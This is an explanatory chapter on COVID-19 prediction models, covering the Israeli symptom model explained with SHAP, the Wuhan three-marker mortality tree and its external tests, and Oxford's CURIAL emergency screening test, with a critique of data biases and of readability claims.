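Besides the shortage of patients, a common argument for classical methods is that doctors can understand them. Two of the best-known models of 2020 are useful tests of that argument. A team at Tel Aviv University used gradient boosting to predict infection from eight yes-or-no questions, and a separate method to explain the predictions. A team in Wuhan used a single decision tree, small enough to fit on a card, to predict death from three blood values. The Wuhan model did not diagnose infection, but it is included here because its readability was its selling point and because researchers in several countries then tried it on their own patients.

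### Readable models and added explanations

A clinician can read a short decision tree or a logistic regression with a few weights directly. Neural networks can't be read this way, so developers often add a second method that tries to explain them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods in Combating Pandemics* (Giuste, Shi and colleagues, 2021), a review of 151 papers, classes large collections of trees as black boxes alongside neural networks. Some classical models, such as random forests and gradient boosting, therefore also need an added explanation.

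Readable models are useful because a doctor can check them before using them. In the Spanish symptom model, fever adds 0.61 to the sum. If a quirk of the training data had made that weight negative, any doctor reading the model would have objected. A doctor would see no obvious sign of the same mistake if it were spread over a million weights in a neural network.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, went further and argued that adding explanations to black boxes is likely to entrench bad practice. An explanation that matched a black box on every patient would just be the model itself, so any other explanation must be wrong for some patients, and the doctor cannot tell which. Rudin recommends building readable models from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial that Rudin co-wrote, questions whether high-stakes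 decisions ever need a black box and advises developers to aim for an equally accurate readable model.

That advice only works if such a model exists. One often seems to exist for tables of blood values. In Milan, for example, logistic regression matched the random forest on AUROC. It is much less clear that one exists for X-rays, because a doctor can't interpret a single pixel on its own.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's distrust of added explanations but propose a different remedy. They argue that current methods are unlikely to give doctors real insight into a decision about one patient, and that hospitals would do better to validate models rigorously, both internally and on outside patients. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, worry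 about how explanations affect the reader. According to a trade-press report on their article, Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they use the term "ersatz understanding" for what happens when a doctor sees a simple account of a complicated model and feels that they understand it, although the decisions still come from the complicated model.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept some of the critics' concerns but hold that clinical validation alone cannot keep people in control of these systems. Ghassemi also sees a use for explanations. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a University of Toronto write-up of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems and to find their flaws and biases. Much of the disagreement is about who the explanation is for. A developer can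 notice an odd pattern across explanations for thousands of patients, but a doctor with one patient and one explanation has nothing to compare it with.

Added explanations work on neural networks as well as on boosted trees, so a team satisfied with them has no reason to avoid deep learning for the sake of readability.

### Israel: eight questions and 99,232 swab results

In 2020 the Israeli Ministry of Health published records of everyone in the country who had taken an RT-PCR test. Zoabi, Deri-Rozov and Shomron (2021) used them in *Machine learning-based prediction of COVID-19 diagnosis based on symptoms* to build a model that a clinic could run without a blood sample or a scanner. It has eight yes-or-no features: male sex, age 60 or over, known contact with an infected person, cough, fever, sore throat, shortness of breath and headache.

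The training data covered 51,831 people tested between 22 and 31 March 2020, of whom 4,769 were infected. The team held back a fifth of these records to decide when to stop adding trees. They then evaluated the model on the 47,401 people tested in the following week, 3,624 of whom were infected. The AUROC was 0.90, with a confidence interval of 0.892 to 0.905. Predicting results from a later week is harder than predicting a random share of results from the same days. It is still not external validation, because the same ministry collected both sets in the same way.

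At one of the decision thresholds the team reported, the model had a sensitivity of 85.76% and a specificity of 79.18%. It would have flagged about 12,200 people in the test week, 26% of the total, and roughly a quarter of those flagged were infected. A country with too few swabs could have tested only the flagged people and found 86% of the infections. The team intended the model for this use. They also suggested using it to screen the general population, but the data support that less well because nearly everyone in the records had already met the ministry's criteria for a test, such as having symptoms or a possible exposure.

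Zoabi and colleagues chose gradient boosting because many researchers regard it as the strongest method for tabular data, not because it is readable. They also noted that it handles missing values without extra work. They did not report how a logistic regression would have done on the same eight questions. That comparison would have taken little effort, and it would have shown how much better, if at all, the less readable model performed.

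The team used SHAP values to explain the model, but they could instead have printed its prediction for every possible patient. Leaving aside missing answers, eight yes-or-no questions allow only 256 combinations, which would fit in a table of a few pages.

### How SHAP values divide up a prediction

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the model's prediction for one patient and its average prediction for everybody.

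In a simplified example, a model uses only two features, fever and cough, and a patient has both. In the Israeli records, 8% of all people tested were infected, compared with 46% of those with a fever and 27% of those with a cough. The paper does not give the figure for people with both symptoms, so this example assumes 60%. It also uses these shares in place of the model's average predictions. The patient's risk is then 52 percentage points above the average, and the task is to divide those points between the two symptoms.

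How much each symptom adds to the risk depends on which is considered first. Adding fever first raises the risk from 8% to 46%, and cough then adds 14 percentage points. Adding cough first raises it from 8% to 27%, and fever then adds 33. A symptom's SHAP value is the average of what it adds in the two orders.

| Order | Points for fever | Points for cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 38 | 14 | 52 |
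| Cough first | 19 fewer than the total, or 33 | 19 | 52 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 35.5 | 16.5 | 52 |

The two values always add up to the full difference, so together they explain the whole prediction. A feature can also have a negative value, as when the absence of fever lowers a patient's predicted risk.

With more features, the calculation averages over every possible order. For feature i, it is

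φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where:

- φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i for this patient.
- n is the number of features.
- S is a set of features that does not include i, and |S| is how many features it contains. The sum runs over every such set.
- v(S) is the model's average prediction when it knows only the patient's values for the features in S.
- The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

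Eight features can be put in 40,320 orders but form only 256 sets, which a computer can work through almost instantly. With 33 features there are more than eight billion sets. Giuste and colleagues note that the developers of SHAP made the calculation practical by finding a much faster method for models built from trees. For boosted trees, the software usually divides the logarithm of the odds among the features, instead of the probability, because the trees' outputs add up to the logarithm of the odds.

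To describe the whole model, Zoabi and colleagues calculated these values for each person and ranked the features by their average absolute value. Fever and cough were key, and contact with an infected person was also important. Being male raised the predicted risk.

### Symptoms that came with the test result

The ministry's records were seriously flawed because officials followed up people who tested positive and recorded their symptoms more thoroughly than those of people who tested negative. Zoabi and colleagues found evidence of this by calculating what share of the people who reported each symptom were infected. The share was 27.4% for cough and 45.9% for fever, but 96.2% for headache and over 92% for both sore throat and shortness of breath.

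Of the 90,839 people who tested negative, only 68 had a recorded headache, or about one in 1,300, compared with one in five of the 8,393 who tested positive. Headaches are not that rare among people who feel ill enough to need a swab. In these records, a headache largely meant that somebody had already followed up a positive result. It is therefore a shortcut that would be useless in a clinic, where patients are asked about their symptoms before they are swabbed.

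The team responded by removing the three suspect symptoms and retraining and retesting the model, which lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.862. They also replaced 10% and then 20% of the "no" answers about symptoms in the test set with blanks, to imitate incomplete reporting, and described the results as still promising. This is a weaker check, because the bias came from fuller recording of infected people's symptoms, and the blanks left those recorded symptoms unchanged. The team also assumed that the large sample helped to overcome the bias, but it could not have, since the same bias affects every additional record.

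Even 0.862 may be too high, because the retrained model kept the question about known contact, and 74% of the people with a recorded contact were infected. Contact with a case does raise the risk a great deal, so some of this association is real. But investigators also ask about contacts after a positive result, and the team did not examine whether the contact data had the same flaw.

Publishing the 0.862 and the reasons for it was good practice because it helps readers judge the model. The flaw was found from a table of counts and some knowledge of how the ministry collected its data, not from SHAP values. If a model treats a headache as near proof of infection, its SHAP value for headache will be large and positive, which accurately describes the model. A doctor would probably find that reasonable, because headache is a known symptom of COVID-19. A logistic regression with a large positive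 weight for headache would have looked just as reasonable.

### Wuhan: three questions about a blood sample

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, started with 375 patients from Wuhan, 174 of whom died. The records contained more than 70 blood measurements. The team used XGBoost to rank them, kept the top three, and trained a single tree on those. The three were lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), C-reactive protein and the share of white blood cells that are lymphocytes. The tree works as follows:

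1. If LDH is 365 units per litre or more, predict death.
2. Otherwise, if C-reactive protein is below 41.2 milligrams per litre, predict survival.
3. Otherwise, predict survival if lymphocytes make up more than 14.7% of white cells, and death if they do not.

A nurse could apply the decision tree from memory. Each step makes medical sense, because LDH and C-reactive protein rise with tissue damage and inflammation, and a low lymphocyte count is common in severe COVID-19. The tree was more than 90% accurate on 110 later patients, and the team reported that it could predict deaths more than ten days ahead.

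Only 13 of those 110 patients died, so predicting that everyone would survive would have been 88% accurate, as Giuste and colleagues point out. The tree did better. Everyone it predicted would survive did, and 81% of those it predicted would die did. It flagged 16 patients, the 13 who died and three who survived, so one or two different outcomes would have changed the result noticeably. Other researchers retrained the tree 1,000 times on random portions of the same data and tested each version on the same 110 patients. The share of predicted deaths that were real averaged 70% and ranged from 52% to 81%, so the published figure was at the top of the range.

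A reader who sees the tree's three thresholds also can't tell how much searching went into choosing them. The Wuhan team had 174 deaths and about 76 candidate features, or 2.3 deaths per feature, far below the usual ten.

Readers also can't tell from the thresholds when the blood was taken. The main test used each patient's latest complete blood sample, which for many patients came shortly before they died or went home. A doctor deciding whom to admit to intensive care has only the first sample. *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value* (Ferreira, 2022) reanalysed the Wuhan data and split the patients into high-LDH and low-LDH groups. Nobody in the low group died when patients were grouped by their last sample, but 9.4% did when they were grouped by their first sample after admission. LDH is still informative at admission, but much of the clean separation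 comes from measuring it late.

### The tree on other hospitals' patients

Three teams tested the tree and reported their results in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which had published the original paper. Barish, Bolourani and colleagues (2021) tried it on patients from 12 acute care hospitals in New York and found that it did not transfer. According to Giuste and colleagues, Barish's team also reanalyzed the Wuhan data and showed that the tree was ineffective for sorting patients at admission, which fits the problem with late blood samples. Dupuis, Montmollin and colleagues (2021) reported that the tree had limited applicability in intensive care. One likely reason is that most patients there are sick enough to have abnormal values for all three markers, so the markers do little to separate them. Quanjel, van Holten and colleagues (2021) tested the tree in the Netherlands, where it predicted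 severity well but not death.

The most detailed numbers come from two COVID-19 hospitals in New Delhi. Makhija, Bhatia and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in the application of a mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, collected data on 841 patients, but only 120 had results for everything the tree needs. Three blood tests do not sound like much to ask for, but for six patients in seven the hospitals had not run them all. The patients who did have them may also have been sicker than the rest. This table shows how the tree did, with counts worked out from the percentages the team published:

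| Outcome | Patients | Tree predicted survival | Tree predicted death | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survived, mild illness | 23 | 21 | 2 | 91% |
| Survived, moderate illness | 42 | 31 | 11 | 74% |
| Survived, severe illness | 30 | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Died | 25 | 3 | 22 | 88% |

In New Delhi, the tree was right about 84 of the 120 patients, or 70%. Predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 79%. The tree caught 88% of the deaths, compared with 100% in Wuhan. Of the 55 patients it predicted would die, 22 did (40%), compared with 81% in Wuhan. Deaths were more common among the New Delhi patients than in the Wuhan test group (21% against 12%), which by itself should have raised the share of predicted deaths that were real. Makhija and colleagues concluded that the tree predicts death well because they compared the 88% of deaths caught in New Delhi with the 81% of predicted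 deaths that were real in Wuhan, which are different measures.

The tree would still have given a hospital useful information for rationing beds, since 62 of the 65 patients it predicted would survive did. Its predictions of death were unreliable, and most were false alarms about people who were very ill but recovered.

The New Delhi team also found a problem with LDH. Laboratories measure it with two kinds of kit, one based on turning lactate into pyruvate and the other on the reverse reaction, and they give different numbers for the same blood. The New Delhi kit has a normal range of 240 to 480 units per litre, while the Wuhan laboratory probably used the kind with a normal range of 135 to 250. Without a conversion, the tree would predict death at its first question for a New Delhi patient with a normal LDH of 400. Makhija and colleagues converted their values, so this does not explain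 their results, but a hospital that copied the published tree might not have known to do so.

Readability did help here. A doctor in New Delhi who reads "LDH of 365 or more" can see that 365 is a normal value in their own laboratory. If LDH had been one of 70 inputs to a network, the same mismatch would have shifted every prediction without any visible sign. Readability also made the model easy to test. Outsiders needed only three blood values and the published thresholds, not the developers' software, and they had results within about a year.

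It is harder to explain why the tree failed. Ferreira thinks overfitting is a possible cause. Makhija and colleagues suggest differences in medical care, age and sex, and even in genes that affect LDH levels. These are conjectures, and their data cannot distinguish between them. Changing the thresholds might not be enough. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality*, a study of a protein that damaged nerve cells release, includes a new model that uses the same three markers with age and sex. The model's AUROC was 0.91 in the patients it was built on, between 0.80 and 0.88 in a second group, and 0.60 in a third. The third group's confidence interval was 0.45 to 0.75, so the model may have been no better than guessing there.

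A different complaint was that the tree gives only a yes or a no, so a patient with an LDH of 366 gets the same answer as one with an LDH of 2,000. *Do not forget interaction* (2020) proposes a logistic regression on the same three values, which gives a probability and is still easy to read. It also adds terms for combinations of the values, though these raised scores of about 97% by only half a point. Later in 2020 the Wuhan group built their own logistic regression from the three values, using 1,479 patients, on the similar grounds that thresholds can mislead when a patient's values are close to them. They warned that laboratory methods and discharge rules at other hospitals might affect how to interpret the score.

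Schwab, Mehrjou and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time Prediction of COVID-19 related Mortality using Electronic Health Records*, compared the tree with their own neural network, which updates a patient's risk of death as new measurements arrive. They trained the neural network on 14,215 American patients, then measured each model's specificity at a sensitivity of at least 95% on another 14,215 patients from the same hospital network and 5,005 from a different one. The neural network beat the tree and the other existing scores in nearly every comparison. This test put the tree at a disadvantage because it only answers yes or no, so it has no threshold that can be adjusted to trade specificity for more sensitivity. The neural network had also learned from about 40 times as many patients. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of data and a graded score than of the effect of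 readability.

The Indian researchers later built their own models, which show how loosely people use the word "interpretable". *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients* (Bhatia, Makhija and colleagues, 2022) applies the word to two XGBoost models. Each combines 100 trees, and the mortality model uses 33 features. The paper prints one sample tree from each model and a set of SHAP plots. The team acknowledged that the plots are not part of the model, and that SHAP works from outside it by measuring how the output changes as the inputs vary. They used SHAP to find the ten most important features for a shorter version, which kept an AUROC of 0.91 for mortality. They tested it only on patients from the same hospitals, which was also true of most of the models that failed elsewhere.

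### Whether people notice a model's mistakes

The argument for readability depends on people noticing when a model goes wrong because they can see how it works. Zoabi and colleagues did not test this with doctors, and few developers did. Giuste and colleagues consider such user studies the most reliable way to judge an explanation, but also expensive and slow. Most teams only checked whether the explanation agreed with medical knowledge, which would not catch the headache problem.

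Experiments outside the COVID-19 literature give mixed results at best. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked members of the public to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants saw a simple model's two features and their weights, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the weights were better at working out what the model would predict but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had more information to take in. Estimating apartment prices is very different from practicing medicine, and doctors know much more about fever than most people know about property, but the study is still direct evidence that people can miss errors in a readable model.

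Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a closer test with 457 American hospital clinicians. Each clinician judged written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, some with a model's prediction, and half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had supposedly used. Without any help, they were right 73% of the time. A good model raised this by 2.9 points, or 4.4 with the heat map. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with the heat map. That 2.2-point difference could easily be chance, even though the biased models' heat maps highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

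## An emergency department screening test in Oxford

The CURIAL project at the University of Oxford took a classical model further into practice than the studies above. In 2020 and 2021 its researchers trained a gradient boosting model on hospital records, tested it on later patients and at three other hospital groups, and ran it live in an emergency department.

According to the University of Oxford (2020), about 350 people a day came to the emergency departments in Oxford and the nearby town of Banbury, and only a few of them had COVID-19. Swab results could take up to 72 hours. The team therefore wanted a test that could rule out infection. Patients with a negative prediction could go to an ordinary ward, while those with a positive one would wait for the swab result in an area with extra precautions.

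### Three classical methods with similar scores

*Rapid triage for COVID-19 using routine clinical data for patients attending hospital* (Soltan, Kouchaki and colleagues, 2020) compared logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on records from Oxford University Hospitals, a group of four teaching hospitals. The records covered 437 infected patients, who had a positive swab between 1 December 2019 and 19 April 2020, and an uninfected group of 114,957 patients who had come to the same hospitals in the two years before that period.

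The features were 23 blood test results, 20 blood gas measurements (a quick analysis of oxygen, acidity and salts in the blood) and seven vital signs, all usually available within an hour of arrival. The team also tried adding how far each blood result had moved since the patient's previous visit. This table gives the AUROC in ten-fold cross-validation, with each row adding to the features in the row above:

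| Features | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood tests | 0.897 | 0.901 | 0.904 |
| Plus blood gas | 0.898 | 0.907 | 0.916 |
| Plus vital signs | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.929 |
| Plus change since earlier blood tests | 0.920 | 0.941 | 0.942 |

The team chose XGBoost because it scored highest. They suggested that the tree methods did better than logistic regression because trees can capture nonlinear effects. They called all three methods "established" and gave no reason for leaving out deep learning, such as a shortage of data or computing power. They examined the finished model with SHAP values but did not give interpretability as a reason for choosing it.

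The team could reasonably have cited a shortage of data as a reason to choose classical machine learning. Although the study had 115,394 patients, only 437 of them were infected. After the team set aside a fifth of the data for testing, about 350 infected patients remained to train a model with 50 features. That is seven per feature, slightly fewer than in the Milan study.

The final model left out the earlier blood results because about a quarter of patients had no previous records at the hospitals. Without those results, XGBoost led logistic regression by only 0.010, so logistic regression, which has readable weights, would have ranked patients almost as well.

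### Why the uninfected patients came from before the pandemic

In the spring of 2020 the hospitals did not test everyone, and the team put the sensitivity of the swab test at about 70%. A patient with a negative swab, or none, might still have had COVID-19. The team excluded all 40,295 such patients and instead used people who came to hospital before December 2019, because they could not have been infected. This also gave the model a wide range of other illnesses to learn from, including 484 cases of influenza.

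The drawback is that infected and uninfected patients again came from different periods, as in Wuhan and Ljubljana. Both groups came from the same hospitals, and the gap was at most two years, compared with eight in Ljubljana. But the infected patients came in winter and spring while the others came all year round, and the way staff gave oxygen or the mix of patients could also have changed in the meantime.

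The model's AUROC was 0.939 on held-out data with equal numbers of infected and pre-pandemic patients. At a decision threshold meant to catch 80% of infections, it had a sensitivity of 77.4% and a specificity of 95.7%.

The team then applied the finished model to all 3,326 patients who came to the hospitals between 20 April and 6 May 2020, 107 of whom had a positive swab. The uninfected patients now came from the same weeks as the infected ones, and the AUROC fell by 0.058 to 0.881. That drop is nearly six times XGBoost's lead over logistic regression, so the choice of comparison patients mattered far more than the choice of algorithm.

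The team reported an accuracy of 92.3% for this test, a negative predictive value of 97.6%, and the share of positive predictions that were right, 46.7%, but not its sensitivity. These figures cannot all describe 3,326 people. An accuracy of 92.3% would mean 256 mistakes, but with 107 infections and 46.7% of positive predictions correct, there could be at most 122. The figures are consistent for a group of about 1,500, so they probably cover only patients who had a swab result. If so, the model caught roughly two-thirds of the infections, well short of the 80% it was set to catch.

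Soltan and colleagues thought the scores were lower because some of the patients with negative swabs were really infected. To check, they replaced everyone without a positive swab with pre-pandemic patients of similar age, sex and ethnicity. The AUROC rose to 0.960 and the negative predictive value to 99.0%.

Missed infections can account for only a small part of that rise. Suppose the AUROC is 0.960 against uninfected people, and that infected patients with false-negative swabs score like other infected patients, so the AUROC between those two groups is 0.5. About 17% of the patients who tested negative would have to be infected to lower the AUROC to 0.881, since 0.83 × 0.960 + 0.17 × 0.5 is about 0.88. But if the swab catches 70% of infections, 107 positive results imply about 46 missed ones, or around 3% of the patients who tested negative.

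Most of the gap therefore probably comes from differences between the patients. Doctors chose whom to swab, so patients who tested negative probably resembled COVID-19 cases more than the average pre-pandemic patient did. The model may also have learned to recognise which period a patient came from. In either case, 0.881 is the better guide to how the model would perform in a hospital, and replacing current patients with pre-pandemic ones repeats the flaw in the training data.

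### Dropping tests to make the model faster

The first model, now called CURIAL-1.0, needed blood gas and clotting tests, which hospitals do not run on everyone. In *Real-world evaluation of rapid and laboratory-free COVID-19 triage for emergency care*, Soltan, Yang and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of tests required. They retrained the model on the same pre-pandemic patients and 701 infected patients from the whole first wave.

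To help decide which features to cut, the team used feature importance, a ranking of features by how much the model relies on them. In the 2020 model, the highest-ranked features included eosinophils and basophils (two kinds of white blood cell) and C-reactive protein. The lymphocyte count, which earlier studies had linked to COVID-19, ranked lower, and the team found that it was often normal when patients arrived. Because parts of the full blood count were informative and a bedside machine could produce one in ten minutes, the team built one model almost entirely on it.

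The team considered more than the ranking when choosing tests. Calcium and methaemoglobin, from the blood gas test, were also near the top in 2020, yet the team dropped the whole blood gas panel because it was not universal and added less overall than the other tests. Dropping it did no harm, because a high rank means only that a model uses a feature, and the model can often do without it when other features carry similar information.

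The table compares the three versions on 22,857 patients who came to the Oxford hospitals in the second wave, 2,012 of them infected, with thresholds meant to give 80% sensitivity:

| Model | Tests needed besides vital signs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURIAL-1.0 | Full blood count, kidney function and salts, liver function, C-reactive protein, clotting, blood gas | 73.6% | 86.6% |
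| CURIAL-Lab | Full blood count, kidney function and salts, liver function, C-reactive protein | 72.9% | 87.3% |
| CURIAL-Rapide | Full blood count | 74.7% | 78.6% |

CURIAL-Lab performed as well as the original model with fewer tests. CURIAL-Rapide gave results without a laboratory but flagged about 21% of uninfected patients, compared with 13% for CURIAL-Lab.

### Four hospital groups

The team next tested the two smaller models on 49,366 emergency admissions at hospitals in Portsmouth, Birmingham and Bedfordshire, none of which had supplied training data. Including the Oxford patients, the tests covered 72,223 people, 4,600 of them infected. Across the three outside groups, the AUROC ranged from 0.858 to 0.881 for CURIAL-Lab and from 0.836 to 0.854 for CURIAL-Rapide. These results were close to those from Oxford's second wave, 0.878 and 0.843, so performance changed little at other hospitals.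 The large drop had already happened in Oxford, when the team first compared infected patients with others from the same weeks.

The decision threshold transferred less well than the ranking. The team set CURIAL-Lab's threshold to catch 90% of infections, but the test caught 84.1% in Portsmouth and 74.3% in Bedfordshire, with specificities of 71.3% and 84.8% respectively. The team thought the difference might reflect the rapid swab machines that Bedfordshire used as its reference test. A hospital that adopted the published threshold could not have known in advance whether it would miss one infection in six or one in four. A short local trial would have let it adjust the threshold.

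All four groups were in England, and the team did not claim that the results would hold elsewhere. The team also checked error rates by sex and ethnicity and found no subgroup that did consistently worse across the sites.

### Combining the model with lateral flow tests

From 23 December 2020, the Oxford hospitals routinely used lateral flow tests on emergency admissions, alongside RT-PCR. These tests detect viral proteins on a swab and give a result in about half an hour without a laboratory. Soltan and colleagues compared the model with lateral flow tests on 3,207 of these emergency patients, 355 of whom were infected.

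The lateral flow test caught 56.9% of infections and gave false positives for 0.2% of uninfected patients. At thresholds set for 80% sensitivity, CURIAL-Lab caught 74.4% of infections with 88.4% specificity, and CURIAL-Rapide caught 78.0% with 80.0% specificity. When the team treated a patient as a suspected case if either the lateral flow test or the model was positive, sensitivity rose to 85.6% with CURIAL-Lab and 88.2% with CURIAL-Rapide.

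An either-or rule can never catch fewer infections than the lateral flow test alone. How many more it catches depends on whether the two tests miss the same people. If their errors were unrelated, the lateral flow test and CURIAL-Rapide would together miss 43.1% × 22.0%, or 9.5%, of infections. They missed 11.8%, so their errors were slightly related, but each test caught many patients whom the other missed. This is plausible because one test detects the virus and the other detects the body's reaction to it.

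The same rule also combines the false alarms from both tests. CURIAL-Rapide helped catch about 111 infections that the lateral flow test had missed, but it wrongly flagged about 570 uninfected patients, roughly five for each extra infection. With CURIAL-Lab the ratio was about three to one. The wrongly flagged patients would have waited for their RT-PCR result in the area with extra precautions. How much this matters depends on how many beds a hospital has in that area and what staff would have done with the same patients without the model.

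### Forty-five minutes in a working emergency department

The live pilot ran at the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford from 18 February to 10 May 2021, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. The team installed two bedside blood analysers and enrolled 520 adults whom staff had placed in beds, since these patients were the sickest and the most likely to need admission. A CURIAL-Rapide result was ready a median of 45 minutes after arrival, compared with 61 minutes for a lateral flow test and 7 hours 37 minutes for RT-PCR. CURIAL-Rapide was fast because the bedside analysers had a blood count ready at a median of 44 minutes, compared with 76 minutes for the laboratory.

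Doctors saw the blood counts but not the predictions, which the team withheld so that they would not influence decisions about where to put patients or whom to test. This made the comparison with the doctors fair, but it also meant the pilot could not show whether using the model would change patients' care or prevent infections.

Of the 520 patients, 436 had an RT-PCR test and ten tested positive. The counts below, which match the published percentages, cover 364 patients and eight infections. The second row shows the judgement of the first doctor to see each patient.

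| | Infected and flagged | Infected and missed | Uninfected and flagged | Uninfected and cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURIAL-Rapide | 7 | 1 | 52 | 304 |
| First doctor | 6 | 2 | 53 | 303 |

The model and the doctors did almost equally well, and the numbers of infected patients they identified differed by one. Soltan and colleagues emphasise that the model cleared 31 of the 53 uninfected patients whom doctors had sent to the area for suspected cases, which would have freed beds. But the model wrongly flagged the other 22, along with 30 uninfected patients whom the doctors had correctly cleared, for a total of 52 false alarms. Following the model instead of the doctors would have moved 31 uninfected patients out of the suspected area and 30 other uninfected patients in. The model might still be useful as a second opinion on patients whom a doctor already suspects, but eight infections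 are too few to show whether that would be safe.

The one infected patient the model missed had no symptoms and a negative lateral flow test. Ten days earlier, the patient had come to the department and tested positive on all three tests, including CURIAL-Rapide. The team suggested that the second RT-PCR had detected leftover viral fragments from a past infection, in which case the model's answer was arguably right.

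### What a negative predictive value of 99.7% means

The pilot's most quoted result is the negative predictive value. It follows from three numbers, the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence p, which is the share of patients who are infected:

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − p) / [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p]

The negative predictive value is the share of patients with a negative result who are uninfected. In the pilot, the specificity was 85.4%, the sensitivity 87.5% and the prevalence 2.3% (10 out of 436). Uninfected patients with a negative result were therefore 0.854 × 0.977 = 0.8344 of all patients, and infected patients whom the test missed were 0.125 × 0.023 = 0.0029. The negative predictive value is 0.8344 / (0.8344 + 0.0029) = 99.7%.

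Calling every patient negative without a test would have been right 97.7% of the time, because that share of the patients was uninfected. The model's 99.7% is therefore a gain of two percentage points over no test.

Those two points matter more than they seem to. Of 1,000 such patients, 23 are infected. Without a test, all 23 would go to ordinary wards. With the model, 837 patients would go there, three of them infected, and the other 163 would wait for a swab result. The risk that an ordinary-ward patient is infected falls from 2.3% to about 0.4%. The University of Oxford's *AI test screens for Covid-19 26% faster than lateral flow tests* (2021) describes the result less carefully, saying that the test correctly ruled out the infection 99.7% of the time. A reader could take that to mean that the model cleared nearly every uninfected patient, when it cleared 85% of them.

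The sensitivity in this calculation is very uncertain because the test detected seven of only eight infections. One more missed infection would have lowered it from 87.5% to 75%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true sensitivities reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 52.9% to 97.8%. The team had planned for a prevalence of 15%, which would have meant about 65 infections among 436 patients, but vaccination and lockdown had reduced the number of cases by the time the pilot ran.

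This uncertainty barely affects the negative predictive value. If the true sensitivity were 52.9%, the model would miss 11 infections per 1,000 patients instead of three, but the negative predictive value would still be 98.7%. At 97.8% sensitivity, it would be 99.9%.

The team had explored the effect of prevalence in the 2020 paper by mixing infected and pre-pandemic patients in different proportions. The table gives their results for the emergency department model, beside the score for calling everyone negative:

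| Prevalence | Model's negative predictive value | Calling everyone negative | Positive predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% | 99% | 13.3% |
| 5% | 99.1% | 95% | 49.3% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 90% | 63.8% |
| 20% | 94.6% | 80% | 76.7% |
| 50% | 82.0% | 50% | 94.4% |

At 1% prevalence, a negative result from the model raises the probability that a patient is uninfected by less than a percentage point, and about seven in eight positive results are false. At 20%, roughly the prevalence among patients admitted in Oxford in early April 2020, a negative result raises that probability by nearly 15 points, but about one in 19 of the patients the model clears is infected. A negative result is therefore most informative when the epidemic is at its worst, but it is also least safe to act on alone then. The figures are probably somewhat optimistic at every prevalence, because the uninfected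 patients in the simulation came from before the pandemic.

### No sign of routine use

The test does not appear to have entered routine use. In September 2021 the University of Oxford announced that the team was applying for an NHS award to fund a national rollout and trials of the test as an aid to doctors' decisions. The lead researcher, Andrew Soltan, told Campbell in *Artificial Intelligence Screens for COVID-19 26% Faster Than Lateral Flow Tests* that nobody yet knew how clinicians would respond to the test or whether it would improve their decisions. He said a randomised trial would give the best evidence.

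The award made its last grants, to nine projects, in March 2023, according to NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence in Health and Care Award*. The government later confirmed that the scheme would take no more applications, in a parliamentary answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. NHS England's *AI in Health and Care Award winners* lists 86 funded projects, and CURIAL is not among them. These sources don't show whether the judges rejected the project or the team never completed the application.

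In later descriptions, the team also reported no use beyond the pilot. Soltan, Thakur and colleagues (2024) retrained the test as a neural network in *A scalable federated learning solution for secondary care using low-cost microcomputing* and described the earlier version as "developed, validated, and piloted". David Eyre, a co-author and consultant at the hospitals, said in Oxford University Hospitals' *Federated learning system safeguards patient data* (2024) that the tool "could have really made a difference during COVID" and that the team hoped to have tools like it in NHS use in the near future.

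## Computing cost, and the Oxford test retrained as a neural network

The Oxford team's later neural network is also relevant to another common reason for choosing classical methods, that deep learning needs expensive computers. Some model builders, including Kukar and colleagues in Ljubljana, gave this reason in their papers, but few measured the cost. How much the cost matters depends on whether a hospital wants to train a model or only run a finished one, and on whether the input is a table of blood values or an image.

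### The argument for cheap training

*Deep forest model for diagnosing COVID-19 from routine blood tests*, written mostly by researchers at Kuwait University, makes the argument most fully. It says that deep networks need huge amounts of data and expensive high-performance computers for training, have too many settings to tune, and are hard to interpret. It describes its own model as affordable for low-income countries because it is cheap to train and uses routine blood tests.

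A deep forest stacks classical tree models in levels. In the Kuwait model, each level has six groups of 250 trees, and each group gives a patient two probabilities, one for being infected and one for not. The next level receives these 12 numbers along with the patient's blood values and can correct the earlier predictions. During training, the software stops adding levels when another would not improve the results. The finished model has four levels, and its prediction is the average of the last level's outputs.

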